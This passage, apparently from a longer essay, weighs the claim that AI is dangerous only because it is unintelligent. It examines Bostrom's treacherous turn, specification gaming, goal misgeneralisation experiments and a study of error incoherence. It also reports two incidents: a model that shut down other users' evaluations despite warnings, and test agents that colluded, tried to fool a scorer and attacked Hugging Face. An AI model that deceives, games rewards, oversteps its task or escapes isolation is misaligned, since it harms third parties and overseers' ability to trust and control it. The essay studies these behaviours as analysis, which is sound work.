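Alexander had attempted that explanation two years earlier in the introduction he linked to, his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), loosely adapted from Bostrom's book. In it, an imaginary questioner says that AIs aren't as smart as rats, let alone humans, and asks whether it is too early to worry. Alexander begins his answer with "Maybe", granting that AI had nothing like humans' flexible intelligence and that no program could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. But he warns that "this apparent safety might be illusory", because progress could speed up sharply around the human level.

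He illustrates this with two invented scales of intelligence. On both, computers match rats in 2020 and gain about two points a year.

| Level reached | Score on first scale | Year | Score on second scale | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| "Village idiot" | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

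For the first thirty years, nobody could tell from the milestones which scale was correct. After that, the gap between machines as clever as an average person and machines as clever as Einstein would be half a century on the first scale and a year on the second. Alexander prefers the second because evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, and the step from an average person to Einstein required no further evolution.

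He also cites the game of Go. In 1997 the best program needed an eleven-stone handicap to beat an eleven-year-old. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

Alexander worked through Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. He imagined 100 colonists whose numbers double every twenty years on a planet that can feed 10 billion. If they began to worry only when the planet was three-quarters full, he calculated, they would have waited 458 years and have six left. His figures are slightly off. The colony would be three-quarters full after about 523 years and completely full about eight years later. His point that waiting so long leaves little time to act still holds, provided that growth is exponential.

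The scales are made up, as Alexander says, and they put all intelligence on one line, which Bundy had called a mistake. Go is also an example of what Bundy meant by narrow skill. A program that becomes superhuman at one board game in six months does not show that general understanding could arrive as quickly. The argument shows only that one cannot tell how much time is left from an AI being "as smart as a rat". Alexander accepts that if progress took many decades or centuries, planning now would be as silly as Ng thought. He and the critics therefore disagree partly about speed, which neither evolution nor Go could settle.

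His description of AI, including the remark about first-grade reading, was soon out of date. An editor's note on a later copy of the *Superintelligence FAQ* says that GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, did better than 89 percent of people on the SAT, LSAT and bar exams. These scores don't prove that such systems are dangerous in the way Bostrom feared.

### When attention and money run short

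A reader posting as vV_Vv made a better version of the critics' case in the comments on Alexander's essay. The reader suggested that worrying about godlike machines while ignoring the nearer risks of modern capitalism was like worrying about asteroids while living in an unstable building in an earthquake zone. The asteroid might be real, but the building's owner has limited money.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, applied this argument to the "too stupid" claim. He thought AI posed no existential threat in the foreseeable future, but he called the opportunity cost "the strongest argument" against dwelling on one and quoted Domingos's sentence in support. He feared that talk of an AI apocalypse would distract policymakers from immediate harms and discourage investment in research on AI's present effects on society. He allowed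 that even a remote chance of disaster might deserve some attention, but objected to giving it too much.

The logical reply does not answer this position, because Calo could accept that present harms do not rule out later ones and still say that people were spending too much on the later ones. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made a similar complaint in the *New York Times* in 2016. She wrote that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and were "a distraction from the very real problems", such as racial and sexual discrimination by algorithms.

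In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of *Human Compatible* for *Physics Today*, Dihal (2020) wished that Russell had asked whether superintelligence deserved so much attention when existing AI was causing enough trouble. She wrote that he did acknowledge that too much focus on it could leave other threats from AI understudied and underfunded. She was happy for a few brilliant people to think about superintelligence, but she stressed "a few".

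The charge of distraction depends on how far each dollar given to long-term risk reduces spending on present harms. The *Superintelligence FAQ* mentions that Musk gave $10 million to study the dangers of superintelligence. If he would otherwise have given it to research on biased algorithms, that research lost the full $10 million. If he would have spent it on rockets, work on present harms lost nothing, and it even gained if his gift made AI a fashionable cause and led other donors to spend an extra $2 million on present harms. For the critics to be right, the reduction must be well above zero, and the money must do more good where it would otherwise have gone, because moving money to a more important problem is not a mistake.

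There is some reason to expect a low figure among committed advocates. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute explains that many of them start from a concern for all future generations and come to AI only because it might affect those generations. For such people, he says, long-term AI competes for attention with nuclear war and global warming, not with near-term AI. Someone who gives up work on nuclear war to study superintelligence takes no effort away from research on biased algorithms. This reasoning is less reassuring about politicians and journalists, who may attend to only one story about AI at a time.

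*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) made the advocates' case for work on AI risk in reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, argued that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He took commercial flying as a crude standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and suggested that people should tolerate no greater risk from technology that might kill everyone. This is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it does not show how to divide a research budget, and Price granted that money and time were finite.

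### Work that serves both concerns

Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people need not choose between short-term and long-term threats when some actions address both. In his 2018 paper he called people focused on near-term AI presentists and those focused on long-term AI futurists, and proposed that they stop fighting each other. He thought the more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. The second group could encourage researchers to care about the effects of their work, look for technical methods that make any AI more beneficial, and support policies that cover all AI. He often recommended emphasising near-term AI because researchers and policymakers were more interested in it.

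The Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, republished a post from the blog Deep Safety that called the contest between the two concerns a "false dichotomy" and itself a distraction. The post argued that more people should work on the safety of current systems, using methods that could extend to more advanced ones. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also thought it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected, partly because decisions about a technology now can heavily constrain later choices. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, called for a clearer account of research priorities than the labels "near-term" and "long-term" provide.

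Work on some present harms is more likely to help with long-term risks than work on others. Research on why vision systems misread a stop sign could plausibly make later systems more reliable too. Correcting a program that exaggerates the risk posed by black defendants seems less likely to help with superintelligence, except by building the habit of checking what such programs do. Baum discussed racial bias in sentencing, one of Crawford's main examples, and acknowledged that present cases might have little effect on the distant future. He said a strict concern for the long term can therefore seem harsh. A funder with one grant to give could still have to choose between reducing sentencing bias and reducing long-term risk.

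### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Nobody in these exchanges had measured whether talk of catastrophe lowers concern about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments in 2024, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Other groups saw headlines about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

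Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the diversion charge is right, ratings of immediate harms should fall at the same time.

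| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

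A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and the adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, the only clear effect is a small *rise* in concern in the first study. The only result that favours the critics, the fall of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly misses the cut-off. The larger third study did not reproduce it. That study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the difference in the same rating, which is consistent with a slight fall but not with one of 0.42.

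People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, also found that concern rises when the message is about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Both results would be surprising if warnings about extinction were crowding out public concern about such harms.

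Some advocates considered the question settled. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes said more carefully in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Her caution was justified, because Hoes and Gilardi measured people's opinions after a single set of headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, people can rate both dangers highly, whereas a foundation has to divide its money between projects. The researchers also asked some participants to rank risks, which does force a choice, but their published test of the diversion charge used the separate ratings. Their participants were also members of the public, whereas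 Calo was worried about policymakers and research funding.

Testing that part of the charge would require knowing what donors and governments would have funded if nobody had warned them about superintelligence. The millions of dollars Crawford cited show that the warnings attracted money, but not whether any of it would otherwise have gone to people studying biased algorithms or unreliable cars.

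## The reply that smarter systems are not automatically safer

Some of the critics, including Domingos, thought people should fund research that makes AI more intelligent. If AI is dangerous because it understands so little, they reasoned, then such research is also safety research.

AI-risk advocates expected this remedy to work for a while and then fail. In 2014, a year before Domingos's book came out, Bostrom described how that might happen.

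### Bostrom's treacherous turn

*Superintelligence* includes a short story, which a college course page reproduces as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the story, AI systems gradually take over trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. They mostly work well, but a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators find that the machines made errors of judgement. Some people call for regulation, while others ask for smarter systems with more common sense. Engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from good data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

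A group of researchers then makes progress towards a general AI. They test it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can do no damage, and its behaviour improves as its intelligence increases. By now objectors are unlikely to be heard, because earlier alarms were false, the statistics suggest that smarter systems are safer, large industries depend on the technology, and the new system has passed its tests. The researchers release it, and it turns on them. "When dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous," Bostrom wrote. He called this reversal the treacherous turn.

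He gave several versions of it. In the simplest, the machine cooperates while it is too weak to win a fight and attacks once it is strong enough. In another, it malfunctions on purpose. The engineers shut it down, draw the wrong lesson from the failure and place more trust in its successor, which has a similar goal.

Another version of the argument does not require the AI to have a long-term plan. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers and earning money, so the sponsor grows happier as the AI's abilities improve. Eventually it becomes clever enough to work out that it could achieve the same goal better by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

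In the first half of his story, Bostrom grants most of what the critics said. The early accidents come from poor judgement, and more intelligence prevents them. Domingos's book had not been published yet, so Bostrom was not replying to it, but he described the inference Domingos would make and explained that it might mislead people because a trend among weak machines does not show what strong ones will do.

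The second half is much harder to assess. A safe machine and a treacherous one would both behave well in the sandbox, so good behaviour there cannot count against the story, and a critic could reasonably ask what evidence would. The version with the electrodes is easier to test because it can begin without deception. It implies that a system with a slightly wrong goal will behave worse as it finds more ways to pursue that goal, and researchers could look for this in small programs.

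### Wrong objectives and bad learning

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described the problem without relying on superintelligence. They thought discussion of extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative, and preferred to discuss accidents as practical problems with existing methods. They sorted accidents by where the design process had gone wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example.

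Amodei and colleagues pointed out that giving a robot the wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase in its way.

Alternatively, the designers may know what they want but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is doing it. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object on the floor. It has to learn from signals that are easier to get, such as whether people look pleased with the office, and these don't always match what people want.

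Finally, the robot may have the right objective but learn badly. It might put its mop into an electrical socket while experimenting, or learn habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory. Mitchell's misread stop sign and Domingos's plastic bag are failures of this kind. Better learning would help with these failures but not with the robot that closes its eyes. Amodei and colleagues wrote for machine-learning researchers, so applying their distinction to the "too stupid" claim is an inference. The distinction is still the clearest technical reason from this period to doubt that intelligence alone would make AI safe.

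They also expected wrong objectives to cause more trouble as systems became more capable, mainly because a more complicated agent has more strategies available, so it is more likely that one of them exploits a flaw in the objective. Another reason was Goodhart's law, the rule from economics that a measure stops being reliable when people use it as a target. For example, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses in an ordinary office may be a fair guide to how much it has cleaned. But if the designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

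These were predictions, and Amodei and colleagues accepted that such problems might not arise in the simple systems of 2016, or that designers could usually correct them without much harm. For example, a company whose advertising software had an obviously faulty objective would lose some revenue until it replaced the software.

Later that year, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described what became a standard example of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Researchers had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into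 other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The agent's skill made things worse, because a less skilled one might never have found the lagoon or learned to time its turns. According to DeepMind (2020), the points awarded during the race had changed which behaviour was best, so an agent that learned the game's scoring perfectly would have had no reason to finish.

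The critics could still claim the boat as an example of stupidity, because the agent had no idea what a race was. OpenAI suggested fixes close to what the critics might have recommended, such as letting the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or training it on many similar games so that it could infer a "common sense" objective. OpenAI warned that this inference could fail too, because an agent that had learned from racing games that the penalty for leaving the road is small might wrongly apply that lesson where the penalty is large. The boat therefore shows that getting better at scoring points doesn't fix a points system that rewards the wrong thing, but it doesn't show that a broader understanding of what people want would also fail.

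Researchers soon produced both kinds of failure in the same programs. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested two standard learning algorithms on a set of very simple games. In some, the reward left out part of what the designers wanted, and a separate measure recorded how well the agent did by their real standard. With some tuning, both algorithms learned to maximise the visible reward quite well but did badly on the separate measure. This was no surprise, since they had no way to discover what the reward left out. They also struggled in the games that tested robustness, where the difficulty was to earn the full reward. The games illustrate the distinction but do not show how often designers set incomplete rewards in practice.

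### Skills and goals can fail separately

The boat pursued a bad objective because people gave it one. By 2019, alignment researchers were also worried that a system given a good objective could learn to pursue a different one.

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed treating robustness, or how well a system keeps working in situations unlike its training, as two quantities instead of the single one engineers usually use. The first is how well the system's skills survive the change of situation, and the second is how well its goal does. A system that loses its skills just breaks, but one that keeps its skills and loses its goal does the wrong thing competently. If it is capable enough, it might obstruct people who try to switch it off. Mikulik concluded that more robustness is not always good, and that people might sometimes prefer a system to become "totally confused".

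That is an odd thing to say to someone like Mitchell, who wanted machines to stop failing on unfamiliar inputs, but it makes sense if they would instead keep working towards the wrong goal.

| | Right goal | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | A car recognises a pedestrian and stops | A boat circles a lagoon and outscores human players |
| Incompetent | A car mistakes a pedestrian for a plastic bag and drives on | A boat with the same faulty scoring steers at random and hits few targets |

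Making a system more competent is an improvement only if its goal is right. Domingos assumed the goal would be right because people set it.

Mikulik admitted that nobody yet had an obvious way to measure skills and goals separately, and readers of *2-D Robustness* disagreed about simple cases. One said that an image program that fails to recognise a panda shows purely a failure of skill. Another asked why this was not a failure of goal, if the goal was to classify pandas accurately. A third noted that any bungled behaviour can be described as the perfect pursuit of some strange goal. But this reader said that people can usually tell incompetence from bad intentions, and that researchers can run further experiments to check. The same reader gave the main reason for wanting the distinction, which is that failures of skill might disappear as systems grow, while failures of goal might get worse.

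Here the advocates and the critics made different predictions, at least in principle. In 2019 there was little evidence for either.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Two years later, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments designed to detect a system keeping its skills while pursuing the wrong goal. The experiments used simple video games in which a computer generates new levels, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising them.

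In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. It earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the researchers' goal. But during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

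They repeated the idea in other games.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with shapes | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89 percent of the time |
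| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

The maze with shapes is the least convincing example. Nothing in the training showed whether the colour or the shape mattered, so the agent was wrong only if people wanted lines. In Keys and Chests, the agent earned points only for opening chests, so half the keys in the test were useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen, which does not suggest high intelligence.

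Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the CoinRun agent had learned to go right or to reach the wall beside which the coin always stood. They built levels in which the agent could pass through that wall, and it kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. A separate part of the program, which estimated how much reward was still to come, gave its highest values to standing at the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. This part had therefore learned a different wrong goal from the part that chose the agent's moves.

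They distinguished a wrong goal from a simple breakdown by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. For the first, that the agent is pursuing some goal, they averaged the probability of the path over all the goals it might have. For the second, that it is following some fixed rule, they averaged over the possible rules. If the agent earned little reward and its path was more probable under the first explanation, they counted the failure as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, this method gave a 99.99 percent probability that an agent was pursuing a goal when it went to where the target used to be. The figure was about 7 percent for an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. This answers Mikulik's question about measurement for very small worlds. In larger ones, the calculation quickly becomes impossible, and it is hard to decide which goals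 to include.

Advocates could conclude from these experiments that even careful designers might write the right objective and still get a system with the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but the agents learned to pursue something else while keeping their skills. The boat's fault was different, because it scored very highly on a faulty objective, while the CoinRun agent scored badly on a sound one.

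But the agents were also brittle in the critics' sense, and more varied training helped. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could handle coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported a learning method that led an agent to pursue the coin in new levels even though it received no reward there. But in the maze, agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until its position in training varied quite widely.

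Those repairs were easy partly because the researchers had created the coincidence that misled the agent, so they knew what it was. The designers of a general-purpose system would have to guess which of the many coincidences in its training mattered. But the experiments did not compare weaker agents with stronger ones, so they don't show that the problem gets worse with intelligence.

Langosco and colleagues thought a wrong goal might be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while incompetence leads only to accidents. Bundy would have objected to treating accidents as the lesser danger, since the accident he feared from the Strategic Defense Initiative was a nuclear war.

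### Are the errors of better models more random?

If advocates were right that failures of skill fade as systems improve, the remaining failures should look increasingly like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*, and most of their results showed the opposite. Several of the researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

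They gave a model the same task many times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that gives a different wrong answer each time has mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues defined incoherence as variance divided by total error. Splitting error into bias and variance is an old method in statistics, and the earlier work they cite on it includes a 2000 paper by Domingos.

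Incoherence is a share of the error, so a model can become more incoherent while making fewer errors of both kinds, as these invented figures show.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 16 | 9 | 25 | 36% |
| Larger model | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about how an AI should behave. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each.

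The clearest result was that, in every setting, the models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Difficulty might have explained this, since harder questions take longer, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same science question or software problem. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but substantially more incoherent.

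The results for model size were more mixed. Larger Qwen3 models did better on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but incoherence stayed about the same or rose on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they improved faster at aiming for the lowest point than at moving towards it consistently.

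Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI would sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is good evidence for the critics' view of how AI fails. It also suggests that the paper-clip machine, which pursues a single goal with perfect persistence, is a poor description of the language models of 2025. Larger models did make fewer mistakes, which fits Domingos's argument, but the researchers doubted that size alone would eliminate incoherent mistakes.

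Averaging several attempts reduces the randomness. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. This is rarely practical for an agent that acts in the world, because it can't undo some actions, such as deleting a database, and try again.

The study is less informative about misspecified objectives, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believed that the training objectives for those tasks were not seriously wrong. They divided bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective and the gap between that objective and what people intended. Greater capability should shrink the first gap, along with the variance, but not the second. They expected the second gap to dominate if people specify objectives badly. Badly specified objectives are essentially Russell's complaint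 about the standard model, and Hägele and colleagues thought their results made research on this problem relatively more important.

Their measure also misses some dangerous behaviour. Suppose an agent performs a task ten times and once skilfully breaks into another company's computers to get the result. The method records variance because the ten attempts differ, but the one bad attempt may have been coherent throughout. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a bias but probably no sinister goal. Random behaviour across attempts is therefore weaker evidence against the advocates than it first appears.

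### Better behaved but riskier

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) said that Claude Mythos Preview, the company's newest model, appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released. It still rated the overall risk from the model's misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company's technical description of the model, quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

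The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reproduces a comparison to mountain guides that Anthropic used to explain this. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients will follow the expert up mountains they would never attempt with the novice.

In a hypothetical software example, an older model does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, causing $100 of damage on average, which comes to 10 cents a task. A newer model does so in one task out of 10,000, but because people trust it with more important systems, the average damage is $5,000. That comes to 50 cents a task, five times as much as the older model.

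This case does not involve a treacherous turn. Anthropic did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, partly because heavy use of its earlier models had shown no sign of them. It gave this argument less weight than before because the new model was a larger increase in ability than usual. Anthropic had seen the model take unwanted actions to complete difficult tasks. These are the company's judgements of its own product, and it also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring and security that would be unacceptable with a more capable model.

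The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes one such action by an earlier version of the model. A researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. In doing so, it also shut down all similar evaluations that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic called this reckless but noted that the word implied nothing about the model's internal reasoning.

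The critics would recognise this as overtrust, since the machine ignored an instruction that any sensible assistant would have followed. But people had given it so much authority because it was good at the work. Overtrust can therefore get worse while reliability improves, if people hand over authority faster than reliability grows. Bundy had worried that narrow skill would lead people to expect too much. The Mythos Preview case suggests that broader skill can create the same problem, which counts against Domingos's claim that more powerful is simply better.

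### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published reports on the attack on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This account follows METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

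OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work of finding a general way to fool the test's automatic scorer, and some took part in experiments that risked their own scores to help the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

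This case belongs with the boat in the table above. The agents pursued a passing score skilfully but did not do what the testers wanted. A less capable system could not have organised such an attack. METR also found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so confusion about the assignment is not enough to explain why they joined.

Human error contributed a great deal. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of them. The agents could communicate because they shared a software service that was not designed to keep users apart. A critic could fairly say that people put too much trust in a faulty test and an inadequate barrier between the agents.

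The agents also made a serious mistake. They found a way to cheat early on, but assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. Much of what the agents did next, including the attack, was an attempt to get around it. Stupidity therefore seems to have made the damage worse, but correcting the mistake would not have made the agents honest. They would have cheated successfully on the first day and left Hugging Face alone. Better hacking skills would not have helped them pass the impossible tasks honestly either.

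The incident also makes the results on incoherence less reassuring. Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's separate attempts, and random errors tend to cancel out when attempts are independent. But the agents in OpenAI's test were reading one another's messages. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never took part in the behaviour, but those that did could pass on a bad idea and build on it.

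METR's account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity. They could establish what the agents did more confidently than why a model would behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wanted such investigations to answer, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. If training had reinforced it, the agents resembled the boat, which did what its scoring rewarded. If training had rewarded only honest work, the agents were closer to the one that ran past the coin.

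## Would a truly intelligent machine understand what we meant?

Mitchell's 2018 article had been about the failings of present machines. In October 2019, the month *Human Compatible* came out, she put the critics' case to Russell. She argued that the superintelligent machine he feared made no sense, because a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also understand people too well to do what he described. If she was right, worry about such a machine would be misplaced, and part (c) of the "too stupid" claim would follow after all.

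### Mitchell's argument

Mitchell's *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* discussed one of Russell's examples, in which people tell a superintelligent system to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and the system decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thought such a machine was implausible. It would surpass people at everything, including what Bostrom's definition of superintelligence calls "general wisdom and social skills", and keep the speed and precision of a computer, but lack the common sense to see that people didn't want to be eliminated.

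Her reason was that human intelligence is "a strongly integrated system" in which emotions, desires and a sense of self cannot easily be separated from reasoning. Even irrational biases may be part of what makes people generally intelligent, because intelligence evolved largely to let them live in groups. She borrowed an illustration from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons constantly perform elaborate calculations, but the person cannot use those calculations to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise be unable to use its own arithmetic circuits.

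Mitchell then applied this to goals. Russell imagined designers inserting an objective into a machine, but Mitchell expected a generally intelligent machine to develop its objectives along with the rest of its mind, by living in human society. She expected common sense, values and social judgement to restrain how it pursued those objectives. She believed general intelligence could not exist without these qualities, though she admitted "I can't prove it". She thought such a machine was many decades away, if not centuries.

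Others had a similar reaction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Russell quotes, said that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal people had given it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for them. A hostile reviewer of *Human Compatible* in *Nature* struggled to find any intelligence in several of Russell's examples, including the cancer cure that gives everyone tumours and a household robot that roasts the family cat for a hungry child.

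Mitchell's argument extends the "too stupid" claim well beyond present machines. Domingos used the plastic bag example to show that present machines lack common sense. On Mitchell's view, any machine that caused Russell's catastrophe would have the same defect, so more intelligence would make machines safer at every level, whereas Bostrom thought this was true only while they were weak. But Domingos could not have used her argument, because their accounts cannot both be true of the same machine. He thought AI was safe because it has no will of its own and people set its goals, while she thought a truly intelligent machine would have its own goals and would be safe because it had grown up among people.

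The argument also offers little reassurance if machines without general intelligence can cause a catastrophe, which was Bundy's worry about the Strategic Defense Initiative. In an interview with Harris (2021), in *Existential risk from AI*, Mitchell herself called giving autonomy to machines that are not intelligent at all "much more of a threat". A climate system that lacked common sense but controlled enough equipment would be such a machine.

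### Understanding people and serving them

AI-risk advocates answered that a machine could understand what people want without acting on it. In an invented version of the climate example, a machine is considering two plans and has predicted two things about each.

| Plan | Share of the carbon target it meets | Share of people who would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Replace every coal and gas power station | 90% | 70% |
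| Kill everyone | 100% | 0% |

A machine that understood people would get the last column right. If its designers built it to meet as much of the carbon target as possible, it would still choose to kill everyone, and it would use its knowledge of what people approve of only to anticipate their resistance. If they built it to seek approval, it would replace the power stations, with exactly the same knowledge. Greater intelligence would make the predictions more accurate, but it would give the first machine no reason to start seeking approval, because replacing the power stations would meet only 90 percent of the target and killing everyone would meet all of it.

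Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Russell traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume and gives the example of a self-driving car, which would not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 because it had become a better driver. He adds that reinforcement-learning algorithms accept any reward signal, so engineers working within the standard model take the thesis for granted.

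The thesis is only about what is possible in principle, so it can show that the climate machine is not a contradiction but not that anyone is likely to build one. Russell's evidence for it is also weaker against Mitchell than against most opponents, because she agreed that people can give a car or a game-playing program any goal they like. She doubted that engineers could do the same with a general intelligence, and Russell's example of the car and the number 17 does not settle that.

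Russell's answer to Brooks has a similar limit. Russell argued that if the best plan for reaching a goal causes problems for people, the goal must have left out something they value. The machine may know about these problems, but it will not count them as problems because its objective does not include them. Brooks had said that the machine would have to understand the harm it was doing. Taken literally, this is compatible with Russell's reply, in which the machine understands the harm and does it anyway. Brooks's point is reassuring only if understanding the harm would also make the machine stop, and the sentence Russell quotes gives no reason to think it would.

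### The nanny and the genie

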